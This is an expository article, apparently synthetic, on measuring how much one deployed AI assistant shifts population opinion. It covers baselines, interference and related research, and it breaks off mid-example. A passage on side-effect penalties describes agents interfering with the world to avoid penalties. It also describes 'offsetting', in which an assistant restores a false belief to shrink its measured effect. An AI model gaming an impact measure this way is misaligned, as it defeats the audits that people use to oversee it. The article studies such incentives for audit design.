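# Counterfactual baselines for attributing population-wide opinion change to one deployed AI assistant

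## What it means to say that an assistant changed public opinion

A large share of a country's adults may consult the same AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, in the same week. A slight lean in its answers could therefore shift opinion across a whole society, even if no single conversation looked like propaganda. A proposed safeguard, called a collective-effect constraint, would require a system's total effect on the opinions of a whole population to stay within a stated limit. Whether a legislature imposes the limit or a company adopts it voluntarily, an auditor has to compare the opinions people hold now with the counterfactual baseline, which is the opinions the population would have held in a specified situation without the assistant. Polls can roughly measure present opinion, but they cannot measure the baseline.

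Suppose 50% of adults supported a carbon tax before a new assistant came out, and 54% supported it a year later, when the assistant had become popular. (The numbers in this and the other worked examples below are invented.) The rise alone does not show that the assistant caused it, because a summer of heatwaves, a fall in fuel prices or a rival assistant could also have raised support.

A rise between two polls may not reflect any change in opinion. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported a September 2026 poll of 2,140 US adults with a margin of sampling error of 2.9 percentage points. The difference between two independent polls with that margin has a margin √2 times as large, or about 4.1 points, so a four-point rise would fall just within it.

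Comparing people who use the assistant with people who do not is no more reliable, because the two groups differed to begin with. The Reuters Institute's international survey, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), found that 10% of respondents used chatbots for news each week, compared with 16% on the far left, 15% on the far right and 18% among the heaviest news consumers. If chatbot users hold stronger political views than everyone else, they may well have held them before they started using chatbots.

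### Potential outcomes

Statisticians describe the problem in terms of potential outcomes, an idea that Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1923 and Donald Rubin later developed into a general theory of causal inference. Each person has one potential outcome for each way the world might have gone, but only one of them happens. The causal effect on that person is the difference between two of these outcomes. The table applies this to five people who rate their support for the carbon tax from 0 to 100.

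| Person | Before launch | Now, with the assistant | Now, without it | Guess A: nothing else changed | Guess B: the news moved people anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 30 | ? | 20 | 28 |
| Ben | 40 | 40 | ? | 40 | 46 |
| Chloe | 50 | 56 | ? | 50 | 56 |
| Dev | 60 | 64 | ? | 60 | 60 |
| Ella | 80 | 80 | ? | 80 | 80 |
| **Mean** | **50** | **54** | **?** | **50** | **54** |

Under guess A, the assistant raised average support by four points. Under guess B, it left the average unchanged, although it raised Ana's support by two points and Dev's by four and lowered Ben's by six. Both guesses fit all the observations. The effect could also be larger than the observed rise. If a scandal would otherwise have lowered the average to 48, the assistant added six points. Polling the same five people again cannot show which guess is right, because their answers only measure what they think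 with the assistant deployed, and the guesses concern what they would have thought without it.

The auditor wants to estimate the population effect, which is the difference in average opinion between a society where the assistant is in use and the same society where nobody has it. This effect is the estimand, the quantity a study sets out to estimate, as distinct from the number it obtains. The unobserved society without the assistant could be one with no chatbots or one where people use a competitor's, so the auditor has to choose between them.

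Medical researchers usually estimate what would have happened without a drug by giving it to half the patients, chosen at random, and measuring the average outcome among the rest. This works when one patient's treatment doesn't affect another patient. But a person who has never used the assistant can pick up its slant from a friend who has, which statisticians call interference.

### The constraint as a formula

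Write P₁ for the distribution of opinions with the assistant, meaning the share of people who hold each possible opinion, and P₀ for the baseline distribution. A collective-effect constraint then takes the form

D(P₁, P₀) ≤ ε

where D is some measure of the distance between the two distributions and ε is the tolerance, the largest distance the rule permits. The formula is short, but D does a great deal of work in it. "Opinion moved" can mean that the average moved, that people spread further apart, or that political camps separated, and these are different distances.

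This example has four voters, two from a Red party and two from a Blue one, and three imaginary deployments that start from the same baseline. The spread is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a voter's opinion from the mean. The party gap, one of several possible measures of polarisation, is the difference between the two parties' average opinions.

| Situation | Red voters | Blue voters | Mean | Spread | Party gap |
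|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40, 60 | 40, 60 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Uniform push | 50, 70 | 50, 70 | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| Stretching | 20, 80 | 20, 80 | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| Sorting | 40, 40 | 60, 60 | 50 | 10 | 20 |

With a tolerance of five points on each measure, the stretching deployment passes on the mean but fails badly on the spread. An auditor who checked only average opinion would approve an assistant that had moved every voter 20 points towards an extreme. The sorting deployment is harder to detect. Two voters hold 40 and two hold 60, exactly as in the baseline, so any distance computed only from the distribution of opinions is zero. The auditor can detect the change only by also recording each voter's party. A rule meant to prevent polarisation between parties therefore has to define P₁ and P₀ over opinion and party together.

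A close published relative of the formula avoids some of this cancelling. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, set out to measure how far a digital platform can steer the people who use it. For any action the firm might take, such as changing a ranking algorithm, they consider how far each participant's data would move from its current value, average those individual distances over the population, and then take the largest average over all the actions open to the firm:

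Power = max over actions f of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is person u's current data, z_f(u) is what the data would be under action f, and E averages over chance. (The original uses a supremum, which covers cases where no single action attains the maximum.) Movements in opposite directions add together in this measure rather than cancel. The result is 10 points for the uniform push, 20 for stretching and 10 for sorting, so all three fail.

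Performative power concerns what a firm could do, but a collective-effect constraint applies to the effects a deployment has already had. A later review, *Performative Prediction* (2023), notes that performative power can also measure the effect of past conduct. Hardt and colleagues leave the choice of distance measure open, so the auditor still has to decide what counts as a change in opinion.

The average of individual distances also has drawbacks. It depends on how each person's two potential outcomes pair up, and even a perfect randomised experiment does not reveal the pairs. An experiment gives the distribution of opinions in each group, which is enough to compare means or spreads but not to show whether Ben in particular would have answered 46. The measure also counts random week-to-week variation in people's answers, so it can be well above zero even where the assistant has no systematic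 effect.

### How opinions move with no assistant present

Guess B in the first table was that opinions would have moved anyway. Social influence alone can move them, and the standard way to describe it is the Friedkin-Johnsen model. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) uses this model to study AI because it balances realism against mathematical convenience, and cites human-subject experiments and real-world data that support it. In the model, each person's next opinion is a weighted average of their innate opinion, which is the view they would return to without social influence, and the current opinions of the people around them.

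xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ · xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) · Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · xⱼ(t)

The left side is person i's opinion at the next step, and xᵢ(0) is their innate opinion. Stubbornness, λᵢ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that the person gives to their innate opinion. Wᵢⱼ is the share of person i's attention that goes to person j, and each person's shares add up to 1.

Let Ana, Ben and Chloe have innate opinions of 20, 50 and 80, and let them start there.

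- Ana has a stubbornness of 0.5 and listens equally to Ben and Chloe, whose opinions average 65. Her next opinion is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 65 = 42.5.
- Ben has a stubbornness of 0.2 and gives a quarter of his attention to Ana and three quarters to Chloe, which also comes to 65. His next opinion is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 65 = 62.
- Chloe has a stubbornness of 0.8 and listens only to Ben. Her next opinion is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 74.

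The average opinion has risen from 50 to 59.5 in one step without any assistant. Chloe barely changes her opinion and the others listen to her, so the group moves toward her view. If the three keep updating, they settle at about 46, 65 and 77, with an average near 63. Opinion change that occurs without the influence under study is called baseline drift. An auditor who used launch-day opinions as the baseline would attribute all of this drift to whichever product was released that week.

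### Opinions held, opinions expressed and behaviour

So far "opinion" has meant what a person thinks. Auditors mostly see what a person expresses, such as a survey answer or a post, and an assistant can change that text without changing what the person thinks. Tsirtsis and colleagues gave nine language models posts that people had written on contested topics and told the models to improve the writing while preserving its voice and meaning. They scored each post before and after on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Models from every family they tested shifted posts in a consistent direction. Google's Gemma 3 12B, for example, moved posts towards "in favour" on feminism and every other topic except atheism, where it moved them towards "against".

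That experiment measured texts, not people. If millions of users accept such edits, a researcher who tracks opinion through social media posts will record a shift on the first day, before anyone has been persuaded. The posts may then persuade people who read them. The model in the same paper therefore represents a person's underlying opinion separately from the version others perceive.

A survey could show a rise in support partly because some of its respondents do not exist. *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* (Dimock, 2026) lists fake respondents and synthetic AI surveys among the reasons polling was hard in the autumn of 2026.

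Behaviour is a third quantity. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, telling it his principles and asking which candidates fitted them. Someone in that position can change their vote without changing any of their opinions, or change their opinions and still vote the same way. Rafael Batista, who studies the social effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may also reinforce the way a user was already leaning, leaving them more confident without having learned much. A poll that asks only "for or against" would miss that change. A constraint has to specify which of these quantities it limits, because a deployment can change one greatly and leave another unchanged.

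### How many people use assistants for political information

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 49% use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024 under a slightly different question, and that 24% use them daily. ChatGPT reaches 44% of adults, Gemini 24% and Copilot 17%. Those shares add up to far more than 49%, so many people must use more than one assistant. Only 13% of adults get news from chatbots, but 60% read the AI summaries at the top of search results.

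Political use is less common, and estimates depend heavily on the question asked. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reported that 8% of adults were using chatbots for this information in mid-October. Labow used a looser question and found that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, while 10% had used or planned to use it to decide whom to vote for. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a March 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, about 56% never used chatbots to learn about politics, which implies that over 40% did so at least occasionally.

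*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), an article on the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, describes how the 8% used them. Of those users, 76% looked up candidates' positions, 71% checked claims they had come across elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose a candidate. The group contained only 427 respondents, so each percentage has a margin of error of nearly six points.

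Such figures allow a rough check on the carbon-tax claim. If an assistant affects only its own users, the change in the population equals the users' share of the population multiplied by their average change. For 8% of adults to lift national support by four points, support among them would have to rise by 50 points, which is hard to believe of any product. If the relevant group is the 21%, the required rise is 19 points. The group could also include everyone who uses a chatbot for anything, on the theory that political slant also affects conversations about work and health. The required rise is then about eight points, or less if users pass their new opinions on to people who have never used a chatbot.

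## What "without the assistant" can mean

Suppose 56% of adults support the carbon tax two years after the launch. To measure what the assistant contributed, the auditor has to subtract a baseline from that figure, and the research literature contains at least six. All the percentages in this table are invented.

| Baseline | The situation it describes | Support | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
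| Launch baseline | Everyone keeps the opinion they held on the day before launch | 50% | +6 |
| No-technology baseline | No assistant of this kind exists, and the rest of the two years happens anyway | 54% | +2 |
| Replacement baseline | This assistant is absent, and its users turn to whatever they would use instead, including rival assistants | 55.5% | +0.5 |
| Version comparison | The same users have the same assistant with one specified change, such as no memory of past chats | 55% | +1 |
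| Random or neutral policy | The same users have a system that picks its political content at random or by a fixed rule of balance | 54.5% | +1.5 |
| Deliberative baseline | Everyone has studied balanced material on the tax and argued it through with others | 60% | −4 |

If the tolerance is one point, the assistant passes under the replacement baseline and the version comparison but fails under the other four. The effect changes sign under the deliberative baseline, where the assistant appears to have held support down. A company that could choose the baseline would have a clear reason to choose replacement.

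The differences between the rows split the six-point change since launch into three parts. Four points would have come without any chatbots (54 − 50), another one and a half from the products people would have used instead of this assistant (55.5 − 54), and only half a point depends on this assistant's existence.

Only the no-technology and replacement baselines describe a world without the assistant in the ordinary sense. The launch baseline is an earlier measurement, the version-comparison and random-policy baselines both keep an assistant running, and the deliberative baseline is an ideal that no country has reached. An auditor who excludes chatbots under the no-technology baseline must also decide whether to exclude the AI summaries at the top of search results, which 60% of US adults read, according to Pew.

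### Sushi, vases and side effects

AI safety researchers met the same choice in much smaller worlds. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted an agent that carries a box across a room to avoid breaking vases on the way, without a programmer having to list everything it must not break. Their method subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward at every step:

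total reward = r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far the actual state has departed from s′, and β is the weight on that departure. d and s′ have the same roles as D and P₀ in a collective-effect constraint. Krakovna and colleagues showed that a badly chosen baseline gives the agent a reason to do harm.

The starting-state baseline is the world as it stood when the agent began work. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal square. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world cannot return to its starting state, so the agent incurs a penalty for something it didn't cause. It can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt, and it did so in the experiments. The launch baseline would give an assistant the same incentive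 to interfere. If a summer of heatwaves were raising support for the carbon tax, an assistant trained to keep opinion at 50% would do best by persuading its users to abandon their new view.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing from the start. Krakovna and colleagues use an agent that is present but idle, and they credit Armstrong and Levinstein with a stricter version in which nobody ever turns the agent on. In both versions the customer still eats the sushi, so the agent has no reason to interfere.

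A different fault appears when the belt carries a vase towards a fall and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as an effect of the agent. The agent can undo that effect by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. Likewise, an assistant that had corrected a false belief about who pays the carbon tax could lower its measured effect by restoring the false belief.

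The stepwise inaction baseline removes that incentive by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Each action is penalized once, so the agent gains nothing by undoing it. But everything the agent did earlier is now part of the baseline. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives the example that if an agent drops a vase from a high-rise, a broken vase is the default outcome by the time the vase lands. The usual fix is to compare two projected futures, one from the actual state and one from the baseline state, with the agent idle in both.

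An audit of public opinion can miss a large cumulative change if it compares each version of an assistant only with the one before. If a company updates its assistant every month and each update raises support by 0.9 points, all twelve updates in a year would pass a one-point limit, although together they would raise support by 10.8 points.

### A random recommender in place of no recommender

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) takes up the side-effects question for recommenders, the programs that choose what appears in a feed. It proposes that a designer estimate, before deployment, how a new recommender would change what people like, and compare that change with "safe shifts", which are changes the designer trusts not to be harmful.

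The simplest safe shift Carroll and colleagues consider is no change, which amounts to a launch baseline. They call it very crude because people's tastes change naturally. To define "naturally", they imagine an omniscient user who can see and digest all existing content, with no recommender narrowing the choice. Nobody can collect data from such a user, so they substitute one whose feed is random. They call the resulting changes "natural preference shifts" and suggest thinking of them as an approximation to having no recommender.

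Their measure of departure treats both a person's preferences, u, and an item of content, x, as lists of numbers. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results, written x·u, gives the value the person gets from the item. The distance between the recommender's shifts and the safe ones is then

D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

where xₜ is the item the person picks at step t from what the recommender offers, uₜ is their preferences under that recommender, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is the preferences they would have had under the safe shift. E averages over chance and Σ adds up the steps. In words, D is how much more people value what the recommender gives them than they would have if their tastes had developed under the baseline. A large D suggests that the recommender has fitted the users to the content.

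D can be zero even when a user's tastes have changed, because positive and negative steps cancel. Suppose, as an invented example, that a user's interest is 0.9 in politics and 0.1 in sport under the recommender, and would have been 0.4 and 0.6 under a random feed. Choosing an article purely about politics adds 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 to D, and choosing one purely about sport adds 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. The user's tastes have changed by the same amount in both cases, but the two steps sum to zero. D is therefore not a distance in the mathematical sense, and an auditor who wants to limit movement in every direction would need a different measure. Carroll and colleagues say other measures could easily replace D.

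They tested the method on simulated users. Their published scores imply a D, measured against the random feed, of about 8.6 for a recommender trained to maximise long-run engagement and 3.7 for one that maximised only immediate engagement. Adding a penalty for departing from the safe shifts cut the long-run recommender's D to 0.7 and its engagement score from 7.5 to 5.3. Measured against the users' initial preferences, the same penalised recommender has a D of −0.9, so negative values do occur in practice. The simulation gave the penalised recommender full knowledge of how its users' tastes changed, which no company has. When it had to learn this from past clicks, it still beat the unpenalised one on the combined score.

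A random feed can still influence users, however. Under it, the simulated users drifted in the opposite direction from the one in which the engagement-seeking recommenders pushed them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, also found drift under a random policy. Their simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, so a recommender that picks topics at random still changes their tastes.

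Farquhar and colleagues were designing agents with no incentive to manipulate "delicate state", such as a person's political beliefs. Their method also needs a "natural" course for those beliefs. They prefer to simulate it under a default policy that the designer trusts. If that is impossible, they suggest assuming a rule for how the beliefs evolve or, failing that, holding them at their current value.

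With a political assistant, the drift would depend on what the random system draws from. Choosing at random among party manifestos gives a party with 2% support as much exposure as one with 40%, while choosing among published articles favours whoever publishes most. An assistant that instead follows a rule of balance, giving equal space to both sides, could well lower support for a policy that 90% of people already accept.

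*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) avoids the difficulty by returning to inaction as the baseline. It defines influence as any difference between how a person's values evolve when the system acts and how they would have evolved under an inaction policy. This definition separates influence from its absence but does not measure how much influence occurred, so a constraint built on it would still need a distance measure and a tolerance.

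### Search engines and Wikipedia as the replacement

Many people who ask a chatbot about a carbon tax would otherwise have looked it up somewhere else. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and their collaborators included that alternative in a randomised trial (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*). They assigned 1,147 UK residents to research political topics with either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine. The topics were climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Each person researched two of the topics and rated true and false statements about all four on a seven-point scale, before and after the research.

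Researching a topic made people's beliefs more accurate, and using a chatbot to do it made almost no difference. In the researchers' statistical model, research widened the gap between belief in true and in false statements by 0.26, and using a chatbot added 0.02 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.13). That interval is wider than the range of effects the team had agreed in advance to treat as negligible, and its upper end is half the effect of research itself. The trial therefore rules out a large difference but not a small one, and a small one could matter to a rule about whole populations.

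The team also asked about political views, which are closer to what a constraint would limit. Researching a topic moved people towards progressive statements and away from conservative ones by 0.23 (0.13 to 0.33), and the chatbot again added only 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.16). Someone who compared chatbot users with people who had done no research would conclude that chatbots shift opinion to the left, but would find almost no shift if they compared chatbot users with people who used a search engine.

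The search group can represent a world without chatbots as long as the search results contain no AI. Luettgau and colleagues point out that most search engines now show AI-generated summaries, so a new trial of the same design would partly compare one AI product with another. This would move its baseline away from no technology and toward replacement. They also note that most of the chatbots in their trial predate those that can search the web.

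Without their chatbot, some users would have watched the news or not looked for political information at all, instead of searching the internet. In the team's separate survey of 2,499 UK adults after the 2024 election, 54% had got political information from television in the previous four weeks, 29% from internet search and 9% from chatbots.

Another replacement for the assistant is an encyclopedia. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read short accounts of the 1919 Seattle General Strike and of 1968 student protests over the representation of ethnic minorities in universities. Some read Wikipedia's accounts, and others read factually accurate summaries by GPT-4o with default, liberal or conservative framing. The readers then gave their opinions on related questions, such as when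 strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Text | Mean opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Difference from default AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | −0.10 |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | – |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.21 |

(The published difference for the liberal framing is 0.21 rather than 0.20 because of rounding.) The default summaries made readers slightly more liberal than Wikipedia did, by about a seventh of a standard deviation. This difference was statistically significant for the whole sample but not for liberals, moderates or conservatives separately.

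The effect may also be near the largest that such summaries can produce. Daniel Karell, the senior author, told PsyPost that the team probably found an effect because few people know these events, and that summaries of the September 11 attacks would probably have shown none (Dolan, 2026, *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*). But in Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), he argued that modest effects could compound for people who consult chatbots often, which one reading session cannot test.

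The British and American results are compatible. The teams used different replacements and asked about different topics, and people hold firmer views on immigration than on a 1919 strike. Both teams gave individuals different texts while the rest of society stayed the same, so the experiments estimate local effects rather than a population effect.

The right-hand column of the table shows a version comparison. Luettgau and colleagues also ran one, in a further study with 1,711 participants, comparing the default GPT-4o with copies they had instructed to persuade users or to flatter their existing beliefs. The difference in belief change was 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.12). Companies can run comparisons like this easily because they control both versions. But a version comparison cannot detect effects that the versions share. If the default and the modified assistant each raised support for the carbon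 tax by five points, the comparison would show no difference.

### The opinions people would reach after deliberation

Some influence is welcome. A voter who changes sides after learning what a policy costs has not obviously been harmed, but a limit on all opinion change would count that change against the assistant. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) therefore compared chatbots with deliberative polls, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions competing experts and then answers the questionnaire again.

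Hewitt and colleagues used the results of four American deliberative polls from 2019 to 2023, which together covered 65 proposals on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting rules and chatbots. They recruited 4,088 US participants and assigned each person one group of proposals and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters discussed the proposals with the model. The rest chatted with it about travel, which separates the effect of discussing the proposals from the effect of talking to a chatbot at all.

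Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support in the chatbot conversations. The association was statistically significant for both the political and the AI questions, but Hewitt and colleagues found no sign of it among people who had talked about travel.

Deliberation had reduced the standard deviation of people's answers by 0.13 on a 0–10 scale, whereas the chatbot conversations increased it by about 0.1, although this increase was not clearly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07). Deliberation had also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the chatbots left it roughly unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more than human opponents do, but did not test this.

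A basic problem with using the deliberative standard as a baseline for a constraint is that it measures whether influence is good, not how large it is. Suppose deliberation moves support for three proposals by +1, +2 and −1 points. An assistant whose effects are +0.1, +0.2 and −0.1 points correlates perfectly with deliberation, but so does one whose effects are thirty times as large, at +3, +6 and −3 points.

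Using the deliberated opinion itself as P₀ causes a different problem, because it counts gaps that no assistant caused. In the table at the start of this section, a country with no assistant would stand at 54%, six points from the deliberative figure of 60%, and so would break a one-point limit. With its assistant deployed and support at 56%, the company could comply only by pushing support up by at least another three points. When a commenter asked whether a baseline should also record how good it is, Vika replied that a baseline indicates what happens by default and is meant to filter out effects the agent did not cause.

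Hewitt and colleagues do not offer their benchmark as a target for training, and they accept that a chatbot might sometimes influence people better than a deliberative poll would. They acknowledge that experts still choose the briefing material and that old polls go out of date, which is why they left out immigration. The benchmark is more useful as a supplement to a constraint than as part of it. An auditor who had already found a large effect could use it to check whether the effect looked like the result of learning.

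### Taking the assistant away is not the same as never launching it

The easiest way to observe people without the assistant is to take it away from some of them. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, uses two imaginary trials to explain why this can give the wrong answer. In the Joining Trial, teenagers who have never used social media either start using it or continue to abstain. In the Quitting Trial, teenagers who have used it daily for two years either stop or continue. Both trials last three weeks.

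Felton's Alice is in the Quitting Trial. Two years of heavy use have given her a habit of comparing herself with other people, and three weeks away may do little to break it. Bill, who is in the Joining Trial, may pick up the same habit within three weeks of starting. So joining could do more harm than quitting undoes. No researcher can run both trials on the same people, because someone who has never joined cannot quit. Duration also matters, since three years away might change Alice in ways that three weeks would not.

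The no-technology baseline is a world where nobody started using chatbots. Half of US adults already use them, so it is easier to recruit for a trial of quitting than for a trial of starting, and the remaining non-users are a poor guide to how everyone else would have responded to starting.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports an experiment that shows how much the effect of switching an algorithm on can differ from the effect of switching it off. It followed 4,965 active US users of X, formerly Twitter, for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed, and 76% of participants were on the algorithmic feed at the start. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the feeds, so some switched the algorithm on, some switched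 it off and the rest kept the feed they had.

| Outcome | Switching on, in percentage points (95% interval) | Switching off, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |

None of the changes from switching the algorithm off was statistically significant. The group that started on the algorithm was three times as large as the other, so a small sample does not explain this. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the opposing party.

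Gauthier and colleagues traced part of the asymmetry to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed users more posts from conservative activists, and some users then followed them. People who had followed such accounts before the experiment continued to see their posts in the chronological feed after the algorithm was switched off. An experimenter who only switched the algorithm off would have concluded that it had no political effect, which is what an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram found.

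The researchers randomised the feed people moved to, but people had chosen the feed they started from. The asymmetry remained after the two groups were weighted to match on age, education and other characteristics, and people who choose a chronological feed may differ in ways surveys don't measure, such as a stronger wish for control. Everyone also stayed on X, so this was a version comparison and did not test the effect of not using X at all.

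A chatbot has no list of followed accounts, but it may have other lasting effects. A user may keep reading a newspaper it recommended, or may simply have changed their mind. If the company in the carbon-tax example switched its assistant off tomorrow, support might still be 56% a month later. The measured effect of removal would then be zero, even though support would have been 55.5% if this assistant had never launched and 54% if no assistant of its kind had existed.

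### Whether "the assistant" is a single treatment

The world with the assistant is also hard for an auditor to describe. The potential-outcomes framework assumes that a treatment has no hidden versions, so that everyone who receives "the assistant" receives the same thing. But a company may change its model several times a year under one product name. Gauthier and colleagues warn that platforms can alter their algorithms during a study without telling the researchers.

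Users of the same model on the same day can also receive different treatments. ChatGPT's memory uses a person's earlier conversations to shape new answers. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) measured memory's effect on answers in the last four days before the US midterms. The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent the same election questions through each person's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off.

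The repetition matters because ChatGPT's answers vary from one run to the next, and comparing two answers with memory off shows how much the slant varies by chance. Two AI judges from different companies then rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), with the memory setting hidden.

In the preliminary results, a personalised and an unpersonalised answer differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two unpersonalised answers did, or about a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. Only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote made an outright recommendation, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

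CITP measured differences in answers and did not measure whether anyone's opinion changed, but the pattern resembles the sorting deployment in the earlier four-voter example. If Democrats and Republicans each receive answers slightly more favourable to their own party, the average slant can stay at zero while the parties move apart. An auditor who tested the product from a single fresh account would miss this pattern. Turning memory off does not remove all information about the user either, because the model often still has access to the user's full name, approximate location and usage data.

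Under one workable definition, the treatment is every version and every personalised answer that the company served under the product's name between two dates. An auditor can then compare this whole history with a world where the product never launched, so twelve small updates cannot pass the audit one at a time. The result would be a single figure for the product, which would not show which feature produced it. If the figure exceeded the limit, the company would need to compare versions, such as memory on and memory off, to find out what to change.

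## How influence between users changes what must be estimated

An estimate of the assistant's effect on opinion over its whole history has to include people who never used it, because users such as Ana can influence non-users such as Ben. Because of this interference, Ben has a potential opinion for every possible list of who in the country has access, rather than just one with the assistant and one without it.

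Write Yᵢ(everyone) for person i's opinion when everyone has access, Yᵢ(nobody) for the same person's opinion when nobody does, and Yᵢ(only i) for the case where person i alone has it. Then

population effect = average over all i of [Yᵢ(everyone) − Yᵢ(nobody)]

local effect = average over all i of [Yᵢ(only i) − Yᵢ(nobody)]

These definitions adapt ones that Felton wrote for the case of teenagers quitting social media. The population effect averages over everyone with access to the product, from those who ignore it to those who open it daily.

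Felton calls the population effect the average global-intervention effect and lists "global average treatment effect", "general-equilibrium effect" and "all-or-nothing effect" as equivalents. Wang and Li (2026), in *Covariate Adjustment Cannot Hurt*, call it the total treatment effect. Economists use "local average treatment effect" for something unrelated, the average effect on a subgroup of people.

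The local effect can also be the effect of one person losing the assistant while everyone else keeps it. Felton compares this to one tenant giving up cigarettes in a cramped, badly ventilated building full of heavy smokers. The tenant still breathes everyone else's smoke, so the benefit of quitting alone is weak evidence of the benefit if the whole building quit.

A trial that recruits strangers can estimate the assistant's local effect but not its population effect. If the participants live in different towns and never meet, they don't influence one another, so the usual statistical assumption of no interference holds within the sample. But each participant has friends outside the trial, and the researchers don't control whether those friends use the assistant.

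### How an assistant reaches people who do not use it

The most obvious way users influence each other is through conversation. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (Bhadra and Schweinberger, 2025) separates two mechanisms, using the example of teenagers and adverts for designer clothes. Spillover occurs when a friend shares the advert with a teenager. Contagion occurs when the friend buys the clothes and wears them, and the teenager wants them without knowing about the advert. Similarly, it is spillover when Ana forwards a chatbot's answer to Ben, and contagion when she repeats an opinion she formed while talking to the chatbot. Contagion is harder to trace because Ben may never hear that a chatbot was involved.

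Some experiments are relevant to the early steps in this process. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports that talking to a chatbot with opinions changed users' opinions and how they communicated. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), people changed their attitudes more if a second AI agent in the conversation accepted the argument before they did. A friend who visibly changes her mind might have the same effect, though the experiment used an AI agent rather than a person.

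Posts spread influence further than conversations do because strangers read them. When language models polish posts, they can shift the stances expressed, and in Tsirtsis and colleagues' opinion model, people's reactions to one another can amplify those shifts.

Shared norms are a third route. Felton describes a teenager who quits social media while her friends stay on it, and so misses much of their social life. Similarly, if colleagues in an office settle arguments by asking an assistant, someone who refuses to use it might still have to respond to its framing of the question. We can only guess how much opinion moves this way.

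Institutions also adapt. Felton suggests that news outlets may publish more negative stories because social media users share them more, which affects readers without accounts. A political party might likewise rewrite its policy pages so that chatbots summarise them favourably.

Adaptation can weaken an assistant's influence too. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) gave 2,144 Americans a three-round conversation with ChatGPT about a misconception each of them held on economic policy. ChatGPT persuaded people less if they saw it as politically biased. Politicians increasingly describe chatbots as partisan. If these attacks increase as the product becomes more popular, conversations will change fewer minds on average once chatbots are widespread than they did in an early trial, and the population effect could be smaller than the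 local effect.

### One product, three different answers

The following invented example shows how far the two effects can diverge. Suppose each person's support for the carbon tax, on a scale from 0 to 100, settles at

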